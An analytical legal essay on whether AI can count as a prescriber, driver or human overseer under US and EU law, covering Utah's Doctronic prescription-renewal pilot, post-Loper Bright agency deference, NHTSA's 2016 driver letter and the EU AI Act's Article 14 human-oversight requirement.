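The law makes drug prescribing depend on a license, although prescribing looks like a function. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug". The phrase doesn't contain "individual" or "natural person", and it leaves licensing largely to the states, which license people. If a state licensed software to prescribe, the state's lawyers could argue that the federal phrase already covers the software. A pharmacist who relied on that argument would be taking a risk, because federal law treats a drug dispensed without a valid prescription as misbranded.

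The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a House bill introduced in January 2025, would remove the doubt by adding a sentence under which a licensed practitioner "includes" AI that meets two conditions. A state must have authorized the AI, under a statute, to prescribe the drug in question, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have approved, cleared or authorized the technology. "Includes" would have the same effect here as "considered" has in the Copyright Act.

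Bills that never passed are weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, so neither side can draw much support from this bill or its predecessors. Supporters could cite its stated aim, to "clarify" that AI can qualify, as a sign that current law already allows it. Opponents could reply that identical bills failed after their introduction in 2021 and 2023, as Rep. Schweikert's office's *Congressman introduces bill that would allow AI to replace your doctor* (2025) mentions. The current bill was still in committee according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, and it will lapse in early January unless it passes. It also doesn't specify who is responsible for a bad prescription, so the states and the courts would have to decide.

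Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions without rewriting its legal definitions to include machines. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive particular rules for a company. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. Its text, which appears in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows Doctronic's AI to authorize a renewal directly to a pharmacist, and the division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. The AI must meet most of the duties of a telehealth provider, and the agreement treats it as meeting some of them if it follows the company's approved procedures.

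The agreement also provides for a human "named prescriber" on the renewals. The division won't discipline this person for relying on the AI if the person is only named on the renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. The prescription may then carry the name of a licensed human who made no decision about it. This may satisfy the wording of federal law, but a court could find that such a renewal isn't really the practitioner's prescription. Utah cannot settle that point, and its agreement leaves federal law in force. Patients can still sue, and other state authorities could still act against the company because the agreement binds only the licensing division.

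So far the problem is mostly theoretical, because physicians still check the AI's work. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions and that physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and so acts as a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. In the second, the physician reviews the renewal soon after the AI has issued it. In the third, physicians would check only a random sample, a role closer to an auditor's.

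In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately. They also complained that nobody had told them about the agreement sooner. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board was also worried about renewals without clinical oversight, and the later phases would move closer to that.

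Results from the first five months give some reason for caution. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 cases, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the physician would not. The sample was small, and some of those physicians may have been too careful. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. The program was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported these figures. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year.

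## When would a US court accept an agency's new reading?

Suppose a federal agency announces that "operator" in a law it administers covers software, and a labor union sues. For forty years, the agency could win by showing that its reading was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the law differently. Lawyers call this deference. Since 2024, federal courts have not deferred to agencies on the meaning of an ambiguous statute. They still defer, within limits, when an agency interprets a regulation it wrote, and NHTSA's definition of "driver" is in a regulation.

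### How agencies lost the benefit of the doubt

The old rule came from *Chevron* (1984), a case about the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to let states treat all the polluting equipment at a plant as one source. The Supreme Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If it hadn't, they had to uphold any permissible reading the agency offered, even if it differed from the agency's earlier one.

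*Brand X* (2005) went further, letting an agency depart from an earlier court ruling unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. An appeals court had ruled that cable internet included a "telecommunications service", which would have brought it under rules designed for telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then classified it as an "information service", and the Supreme Court sided with the FCC. The FCC used this freedom to reverse its classification of broadband in 2015, 2018 and 2024. A regulator could have reinterpreted "operator" the same way, including software under one president and excluding it under the next.

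That ended with the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had objected to a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies act and how courts review them, and which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that an ambiguous statute still has a best reading, the one a court would reach if no agency were involved, and that any other reading is impermissible, however sensible. He also criticized *Brand X* for making judges set aside their own precedents.

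In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit applied this to broadband. It held that "information service" is the best reading, so the FCC cannot simply switch back.

Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, thought that Congress knows it will leave gaps in technical laws and would usually prefer experts to fill them. At oral argument she had used a future law on artificial intelligence as an example, since Congress could hardly foresee what such a law would have to cover. Chief Justice Roberts replied in the majority opinion that an ambiguity is not a grant of power, because Congress may have failed to consider the question. That describes the older laws on human operators fairly well. When Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, it presumably had no view on software or on which body should decide about it, so Kagan's argument would be stronger for a law passed today.

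Agencies still often win. A Justice Department attorney said in January that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes since *Loper Bright* (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends agencies in court, so it isn't neutral. But the losses can be large. The Eighth Circuit recently refused to defer to a *Chevron*-era Federal Reserve rule that capped card swipe fees at 21 cents, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that favors limits on agency power. Another appeals court had upheld the rule in 2014.

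The plaintiff in that case, a truck stop called Corner Post, opened years after the Federal Reserve issued the rule. The Supreme Court let it sue in 2024 because the six-year time limit for such challenges runs from the date a rule first injures the plaintiff. An agency that redefines "operator" by regulation could therefore face a challenge long afterwards from a company founded after the regulation was issued.

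### What an agency can still rely on

*Loper Bright* left agencies three kinds of support. The weakest is *Skidmore* respect, named after a 1944 case, under which courts give weight to an agency's opinion if it is persuasive. The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. A reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has never changed it. A new reading that applies an old term to a new machine therefore starts at a disadvantage, though the Supreme Court accepted that an agency's view can be particularly informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

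Appeals courts disagree about how much weight *Skidmore* gives an agency's reading. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* describes a Ninth Circuit panel that adopted an immigration board's reading. Two law professors complained that the panel hadn't worked out the best reading for itself. The Fourth Circuit followed the Ninth, while the Fifth Circuit has questioned whether *Skidmore* adds much. If a judge must find the best reading anyway, it is hard to see how respect for the agency's reading can do more than break a tie.

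An agency's position is much stronger when Congress has expressly delegated to it the power to define a particular term, because the court then enforces that choice. One example in *Loper Bright* is a law requiring companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the NRC's own regulations. But Congress itself defined "operator" as an individual, so the NRC has no similar freedom to decide that software can be one.

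Congress can also delegate by choosing a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A law that required "appropriate supervision" of a reactor would leave the NRC considerable room to accept an automated supervisor. The court would check whether the NRC had stayed within the word's limits and reasoned sensibly.

The Supreme Court enforced limits on an agency's power to give meaning to a statute in a 2026 decision about the Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges. The commission has the power to describe the "extraordinary and compelling reasons" that may justify releasing a prisoner early, but the Court held that some changes in sentencing law could not count as such reasons, regardless of the commission's view. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* reports that Justice Barrett cited *Loper Bright* for the principle that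 an agency may give meaning to a statute only within boundaries that Congress set and courts identify.

An agency might also concede that courts decide what "driver" means but claim deference when it applies the word to a particular car. In November 2025, a divided D.C. Circuit upheld efficiency standards for gas furnaces (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *D.C. Circuit Splits on Application of Loper Bright to Furnace Regulations*, 2025). The gas industry's supporters objected that courts should not defer to an agency just because it has applied a statute to undisputed facts (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*). On June 8, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the ruling after the government conceded an error, and sent the case back (Birle, *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*, 2026). That order doesn't decide the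 legal point, but an agency would be unwise to base a redefinition on this argument.

### When the agency wrote the words itself

A separate rule, named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), applies to regulations. In that case, police officers wanted overtime pay, and their claim depended on whether their wages were "subject to" deductions under a Labor Department regulation. The Supreme Court accepted the department's interpretation of that phrase.

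In *Kisor v. Wilkie*, the Supreme Court (2019) came within one vote of abolishing this deference. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first application in 1982, and the dispute concerned which military records were "relevant" under a regulation. Justice Kagan kept the *Auer* doctrine but listed conditions that an agency's reading must meet:

- The regulation is genuinely ambiguous, even after the judge has studied its text, structure, history and purpose.
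- The agency's reading falls within the range of meanings that this study leaves open.
- The reading is the agency's official position, issued by people and in a form that normally make policy.
- It draws on the agency's expertise.
- It reflects fair and considered judgment, so it can't be a position invented for a lawsuit or one that takes regulated companies by surprise.

Kagan gave the example of a traveler carrying a jar of truffle pâté. Whether the airport limit on liquids and gels applies depends on why the security agency restricts them, and the agency knows that better than a judge. She also reasoned that the agency that wrote a rule usually knows what it was supposed to cover. But she conceded that this second reason is weaker when the drafters never foresaw the problem, and weaker still when a long time has passed. Almost every rule that mentions a driver is old and was drafted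 without AI drivers in mind.

A judge can easily avoid the question of deference by finding a regulation unambiguous. When Kisor's case returned to the appeals court, the judges still ruled against him, finding the word "relevant" unambiguous in its context.

*Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry* (Hammond and Walker, 2025) covers more than 900 decisions that cited *Kisor* in its first five years and about 170 that cited only the older cases. Federal courts upheld the agency's reading 57 percent of the time. When courts considered whether the regulation was ambiguous, they found it clear in about two-thirds of cases. Agencies won 52 percent of the cases where the court found the regulation clear and 84 percent of those where the court found it ambiguous.

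The gap suggests that most of the dispute is over the first condition, but it isn't an exact measure of the effect of deference, because a judge who already agrees with the agency may be more willing to call a text ambiguous. Hammond and Walker also found that courts that deferred worked through all five conditions only 42 percent of the time, so a litigant can't be sure which conditions will matter.

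*Auer* deference may not last. Roberts supplied the deciding vote for it in 2019 but did not join the part of Kagan's opinion that reconciled it with the Administrative Procedure Act. Five years later, he read the same section as not instructing courts to defer on questions of law. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States* argues that *Auer* and *Kisor* are incompatible with that reading. Chief Judge Sutton of the Sixth Circuit has raised the same issue in a concurring opinion, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Sixth Circuit Highlights Loper Bright's Impact on Other Deference Regimes*. Only the Supreme Court can overrule its precedents, so lower courts must still apply *Kisor*.

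A case now before the Court could affect the doctrine. Kendrick Beaird received a longer sentence because his gun could take a "large capacity magazine". The sentencing guidelines don't define that phrase, but the Sentencing Commission's commentary defines it as a magazine that holds more than 15 rounds, and Beaird's held 17. Under *Stinson* (1993), courts must follow the commentary unless it is plainly wrong or violates another law, as Reason's *A new Supreme Court case tests the limits of judicial deference* (2026) explains. The *Stinson* test came from the earlier cases that *Auer* relied on, and appeals courts disagree about whether *Kisor* tightened it, according to *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026).

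The Court heard the case on October 13 and had not decided it by early December (Supreme Court docket, *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025)). The government asked the justices to set aside the judgment against Beaird, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend *Stinson*. Gorsuch warned that binding commentary would leave "a pretty big hole in *Loper Bright*". Roberts doubted that *Loper Bright* was relevant, because the commission belongs to the judicial branch and gives nonbinding advice (Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026)). Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* also found the Court skeptical of ending the deference.

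If Roberts's distinction prevails, courts may keep deferring to the commission, but that would not help NHTSA, which is an executive agency. A broad ruling against *Stinson* would matter more for how "driver" is read, because it could invite a direct challenge to *Auer*.

### What an agency must do when it changes its mind

The procedure for changing an interpretation is simple. The Labor Department decided in 2006 that mortgage-loan officers were exempt from overtime pay, then decided in 2010 that they weren't. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't need public notice and comment to reverse an interpretive rule, because it didn't need them to issue the rule. But a court is less likely to find an agency's latest interpretation persuasive if the agency has a record of reversals.

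The agency must also give reasons. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) concerned the FCC's decision to start treating a single expletive on television as indecent. The Court held, by five votes to four, that an agency changing its policy must show that it is aware of the change and give good reasons for the new policy. The agency need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain the change more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

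The Labor Department failed to meet this standard in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). For decades it had accepted that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisors, the employees who greet customers and recommend repairs. In 2011 it issued a rule reversing that position. The Court refused to defer to the rule because the department had barely explained the change, even though dealers had built their pay arrangements around the old position. A trucking company that bought driverless trucks because FMCSA had called software a driver could make a similar complaint if the agency later changed its mind without addressing the investment.

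In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), makers of flavored vaping liquids claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told them one thing about the evidence they needed and then rejected their applications for lacking something else. The Supreme Court asked first whether the agency had changed its policy and, if so, whether it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons for it. The Court unanimously found that the FDA's decisions were broadly consistent with its earlier guidance, so most of the claim failed at the first question.

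The first question will often help an agency that is classifying a new machine. Before 2016, NHTSA seems never to have decided whether software could be a driver, so the letter did not reverse an earlier position. An agency that has repeatedly described drivers as human would have more to explain.

In 1981 NHTSA dropped a requirement that new cars have air bags or automatic seat belts, because it had come to doubt that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary in *State Farm* (1983) because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring air bags alone. The same duty to give reasons applies to NHTSA's pending proposal on brake pedals. State licensing officials have asked for concrete requirements on how a passenger can make the car stop. If NHTSA drops the pedal requirement in its final rule without explaining why it rejected an alternative such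 as a stop button, an opponent could cite *State Farm*.

### Bump stocks and gun kits

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has recently tried twice to apply old statutory terms to new devices. It lost one case and won the other, and neither outcome depended on deference to the agency.

The first device was the bump stock, which lets a rifle slide back and forth so that the trigger repeatedly strikes the shooter's stationary finger. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger". ATF had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. It reversed itself in 2018, after a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert.

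In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Court ruled against ATF by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, based his reading on how the mechanism works. He found that the trigger has to reset and function again for every shot, however quickly that happens, and that the firing isn't automatic because the shooter must also keep pushing the rifle forward. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought that a "single function of the trigger" meant a single action by the shooter, who pulls once and then holds still. On her reading, the law covers what a machine gun does for the person firing it.

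The second case concerned kits of parts that a buyer can assemble into a working gun. The Gun Control Act covers any weapon that will fire a projectile, "is designed to" do so or "may readily be converted" to do so. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that the Act covers some of these kits, and manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule before ATF had applied it. The Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Gorsuch described one kit that a novice had turned into a pistol in 21 minutes with common tools. He also pointed out that people call unfinished products by the name of the finished one, such as a "table" that arrives in a flat box.

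ATF's case was much easier because the challengers attacked the rule on its face, which meant arguing that the statute could never cover a kit. One kit that the statute clearly covered was enough to defeat them. The Court left open whether the statute covers kits that need much more work, so a company that makes such a kit can still sue over its own product.

But the two statutes also differ in how they describe their subject. The gun law refers to what an object is designed to do or can be converted to do, so it can cover a new kind of object. The machine-gun definition describes a mechanical event, so it doesn't cover a device that produces the same result another way. Rules for human operators contain both kinds of language. "Whoever controls the vehicle" would resemble the gun law, while "the occupant seated behind the steering control" looks more like the machine-gun definition, on which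 ATF lost.

### When a reading is too important for an agency

A court may reject even a plausible reading if it would give the agency power of vast economic or political significance. Under the major-questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim such power. The justices are especially suspicious when an agency finds the power in an old and rarely used provision, or when Congress has considered the same policy and declined to enact it.

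The doctrine would hardly affect a letter about one company's car design. It might matter if FMCSA interpreted "driver" to open the whole trucking industry to software, since about two million Americans work as heavy truck drivers and Congress has not yet passed the bills that would do this. It could also matter if the FDA tried to let software prescribe drugs through interpretation, because states have traditionally decided who may practice medicine.

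The major questions doctrine could block these readings even though they would remove a burden rather than impose one. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt, which the government had justified as a power to "waive or modify" loan rules. The trucking agency's better defense would be that Congress created it to decide how trucks can operate safely. In *West Virginia*, by contrast, the Court thought the EPA was making national energy policy, which lay outside its expertise.

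### Would the 2016 letter survive?

NHTSA was interpreting a regulation in its letter to Google, so the *Kisor* test applies. The regulation requires the driver to be an "occupant" who is "seated" behind the steering control. NHTSA would have to persuade a court that these words are genuinely ambiguous when a car has no accessible steering control.

NHTSA's best argument is that nobody in such a car can meet the definition of "driver." Yet dozens of provisions assume that every car has a driver, because they require some control or signal to be within the driver's reach or sight. If so, the court has to treat those provisions as void, treat every such car as illegal, or find the nearest equivalent to a driver. NHTSA chose the nearest equivalent, which kept the provisions in force. Kagan's opinion says that real ambiguity can come from problems an agency could not reasonably have foreseen.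 *VanDerStok* might also help a little, since the Court was willing to read an everyday noun in light of a thing's function, and driving is a function.

The argument against accepting the new reading is that a definition nobody satisfies is empty rather than ambiguous. To count software as a driver, a judge would have to delete "occupant" and "seated" and keep only the reference to steering. Kagan's opinion warns against letting an agency create a new regulation "under the guise of interpreting" an old one. In its letter, NHTSA supported its reading by describing a trend from antilock brakes to automatic emergency braking to fully computer-driven cars. That trend is a good reason to amend the definition, but it doesn't help establish what "occupant" meant when NHTSA wrote it.

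If a judge did find the text ambiguous, the remaining conditions would be more evenly split for and against the new reading. NHTSA's chief counsel wrote the letter, and the agency published it. IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver* reported that the Transportation Secretary publicly called it "our interpretation", which suggests an official position. Vehicle controls are well within NHTSA's expertise. The agency also wrote the letter after almost three months of study, with no lawsuit pending.

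Kagan's opinion cites an old case of deference to an agency's letters to third parties as an example of courts paying too little attention to context. It also cites with approval a decision that refused deference because the agency had disclaimed the authority of its own guidance. NHTSA came close to such a disclaimer when it limited its letter to Google's facts and reserved the right to revoke it. In the Federal Register in 2020, it described the car as a "novel, theoretical design" and withdrew the part of the letter about testing. In 2022, it thought adding "human" to the definition would be superfluous. A court would be entitled to ask which of these views was NHTSA's considered judgment.

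A court would probably reject the software reading, most likely because it fails the first condition. *Skidmore* respect would not change that result, because the agency never explains in its letter how software can be an occupant. The reading would have had a better chance before *Kisor*, when courts rejected an agency's reading only if it was plainly wrong.

If a court rejected the agency's new reading, it might not hurt the manufacturer much. If the car has no driver, the court could conclude that a rule about controls within the driver's reach doesn't apply, which was the first reading Google proposed. It could also conclude that the car breaks the rule. Neither conclusion would affect the requirement for a brake pedal, which doesn't depend on who the driver is.

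The outcome also depends on how the dispute reaches a judge. If a later NHTSA abandoned the letter and sought penalties from a company that had relied on it, the company could invoke *Kisor*'s rule against unfair surprise, and courts generally refuse to punish people who lacked fair warning. Even a letter that misread the definition would protect the company. If instead someone injured in a crash sued the company and argued that the car had never met the federal standards, the court would have to decide what "driver" means, and the letter would offer far less protection. Many agency readings are never challenged in either way. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024) points out that *Loper Bright* directs courts and does not legally bind agencies. A generous reading can therefore last for years if nobody with a right to sue objects.

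NHTSA could remove most of the risk that a court rejects its reading by amending the definition of "driver". The vehicle safety statute requires standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms, but it lets NHTSA decide how a standard describes the driver. A court would probably uphold a definition that included software if NHTSA gave public notice and explained the change adequately.

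### Five questions in order

A lawyer who wants to predict whether a court will accept an agency's new reading can work through these questions:

1. Who wrote the term? If Congress did, the court decides the meaning for itself and the agency's view is only evidence. If the agency did, *Kisor* applies for now, and the agency can also rewrite the term.
2. Did Congress delegate the power to define it? Phrases like "as defined by regulations" and words like "appropriate" are the usual signs. If the reading would transform a whole industry, the court may demand a clearer sign.
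3. Is the text open? A word for a function leaves more room than a description of a body, a seat or a mechanism. If the text is closed, the agency loses unless it has the power to amend it and does so.
4. Did the agency explain the change? It should admit that it is changing position, give good reasons and deal with anyone who relied on the old view.
5. Did it give notice? A binding rule normally needs public notice and comment. An interpretive rule doesn't, but it has no legal force of its own.

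| Agency action | Who wrote the term | Power to define or rewrite it | Is the text open? | Explanation and notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATF counts bump stocks as machine guns | Congress | No | No | Both | Lost in 2024 |
| ATF counts some gun kits as firearms | Congress | No express power to define "firearm" | Yes, for some kits | Both | Survived a challenge to the whole rule in 2025 |
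| NHTSA calls Google's software the driver | NHTSA | Yes, by rulemaking | Barely | Explanation only | Would probably lose |
| NHTSA drops the brake pedal for cars without manual controls | NHTSA | Yes, by rulemaking | Doesn't matter, since NHTSA is changing the text | Notice given; final reasons still to come | Would probably win if the reasons are good |
| NRC reads "operator" to include software (hypothetical) | Congress | No | No, because it means an "individual" | Neither could save it | Would lose |

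These rules apply to federal agencies. When a state motor vehicle department interprets "driver" in a traffic code, state law determines how much the state's courts defer. Florida's voters amended the state constitution in 2018 to forbid judges from deferring to a state agency's reading of a statute or rule, while other states still allow some deference. Courts in different states could therefore disagree on whether to accept the same reading of "driver".

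## Could the EU AI Act's human overseer be an AI?

Article 14, the EU AI Act's main human-oversight clause, requires oversight by "natural persons", a phrase no regulator or court could plausibly read to include software. This leaves less room for dispute than the word "driver" does in US law, where the outcome depends on whether the word is ambiguous and whose reading a court will accept. The Act is more open to interpretation on how much the human has to do and how much of the monitoring a second AI system can take over.

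Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Others are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates. Self-driving cars mostly fall outside Article 14 because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but Article 14 does not bind carmakers directly. Germany requires a human technical supervisor for robotaxis under its own road law.

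### Why "natural persons" does not stretch

Article 3 defines both the provider and the deployer as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", but defines an AI system as "a machine-based system". If an AI agent starts a second agent to check its work, the deployer is still the company that runs them both, not the first agent.

"Other body" is the only open-ended phrase in the definition of a deployer, and it ends a list of people and organizations. A deployer must also cooperate with the authorities and inform workers' representatives, duties that suit an organization better than a program. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons, an AI might qualify as a deployer. It still could not be the overseer, because the Act mentions only natural persons for that role.

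The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The French text has "personnes physiques", and every language version of an EU law is equally authoritative. Annex III also uses "natural persons" for the people whom AI systems evaluate. If software were a natural person, a program that rated the creditworthiness of other programs would presumably be high-risk too.

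Article 14(5) sets an even stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two natural persons have separately verified and confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. In Baum and Laux's terms, they are gates. Two independent face-recognition programs could not replace them, even if the programs made fewer mistakes.

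EU or national law may lift the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the check would be disproportionate. The rest of Article 14 still applies. The drafters evidently foresaw that a human requirement might sometimes be too burdensome, so they let legislatures lift it in named fields.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14(4) lists what a provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

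- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

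The list describes abilities and does not require the overseer to look at every output. This fits Baum and Laux's view of the overseer as a switch. They also write that a person can correct a system while it runs, afterwards from its logs, or beforehand by setting limits on what it may do. They think setting limits beforehand may still work for agents that act too fast for anyone to correct while they run.

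The wording allows this only up to a point. Natural persons must be able to oversee the system while it is in use and override it in a particular situation. A company that set careful limits on Monday and left the agent alone until Friday would probably not comply. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" might excuse the lack of a real-time override for actions that take milliseconds, provided someone could still stop the whole system. The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet had to decide this.

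Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its context and its "level of autonomy", so more autonomy calls for stronger oversight. This makes it difficult for a provider to argue that close oversight of a highly autonomous agent is disproportionate because it would cancel the benefit of the autonomy.

### How much can a second AI do?

The Act provides for the overseer to have technical help. It mentions "human-machine interface tools" and tools for interpreting output, and Article 26 requires deployers to support their overseers. A second AI system could read logs, pick out unusual cases, explain a score or pause the first system when something looks wrong.

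An AI monitor may also help a provider satisfy Article 15, under which a high-risk system can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The monitor is therefore a legitimate safety feature under the Act, but it does not replace the human, because Article 14(2) directs human oversight particularly at the risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.

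The Act sets no threshold for when AI help for a human overseer becomes a substitute for the overseer. Baum and Laux draw a distinction that could serve as one, although they did not design it as a legal test. They ask whether a person could in principle have reached the same judgment by independent means, or could judge only from the system's own picture of the situation. A recruiter who can open the original application is in a better position than one who sees only a second AI's summary and a green tick. Baum and Laux argue that effective oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system under scrutiny. Without that independence, an overseer has no good way of knowing when to press the stop button.

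By the same reasoning, Article 26 would rule out an overseer in name only, like the physician named on Doctronic's renewals in Utah, because it requires the overseer to have competence, training, authority and support. Experiments are needed to measure how well people do the job even when they have all four.

### Who decides what "effectively" means?

For most of the purposes in Annex III, including hiring, the provider makes the first decision by assessing its own compliance before it sells the system. National market surveillance authorities can check compliance afterwards. If a dispute reaches a national court, that court can ask the Court of Justice what the Act means, and the answer binds courts throughout the Union. The Court of Justice considers a law's wording, context and purpose and reaches its own view, much as US courts now do with statutes.

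The European Commission's guidelines on the Act have about the same standing as a letter from NHTSA. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements for those systems, which would presumably include oversight.

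Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The draft that covers human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development.

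That draft might specify when an alert has to reach a person or what information the person must see, and most providers would follow it to gain the presumption of conformity. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the committee's members come largely from industry, and that academics and civil society groups take little part. Such a committee may well be generous in allowing AI tools, but it cannot accept an AI overseer, because a standard sets out how to meet Article 14 and cannot amend it. The Court of Justice also held in 2016 that it may interpret harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law.

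The Commission does have one stronger power, which is to add purposes to the high-risk list or, under stricter conditions, remove them. If it removed a purpose, the systems used for that purpose would no longer need an overseer under Article 14. This would resemble exempting a whole class of systems, and would also lift the Act's other high-risk requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

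### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
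| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Some systems will be exempt for longer under a transitional rule described in the European Commission's draft. A system already on the market by a cut-off date has to comply only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The rule will probably matter less for AI agents than for older software, because providers tend to rebuild agents often.

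The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or the duty in Article 26 to assign competent people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act, and both are the same there as in 2024.

Little can be inferred from this, because the legislature was mainly responding to late standards and unprepared national authorities. In the preamble to *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), it committed to making compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". Nobody reconsidered whether the overseer had to be human. However, the EU can amend the Act fairly quickly when its institutions agree, since less than eight months passed between the Commission's proposal and the signature.

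The Act's new Article 2(13) may matter more. It allows the Commission to limit particular requirements, including Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products. The Commission can do so only where another EU product law already gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It has until August 2, 2027, to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

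A manufacturer could argue that a sectoral rule requiring a well-tested automatic shutdown protects people as well as a human overseer does. If the Commission agreed, that product could go without a human overseer even if Article 14 were never amended. The argument is more promising for physical safety, which a manufacturer can test, than for fundamental rights. It doesn't apply to hiring or credit scoring, because Article 2(13) does not cover the purposes in Annex III.

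### Can anyone oversee an AI agent in this way?

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 14 requires a human, but object that it presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. An overseer can follow a system only if its behavior is intelligible in real time, and agents may act faster than people can read, often alongside other agents. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance which events should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent that meets new situations. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after the agent has made a payment or sent an email.

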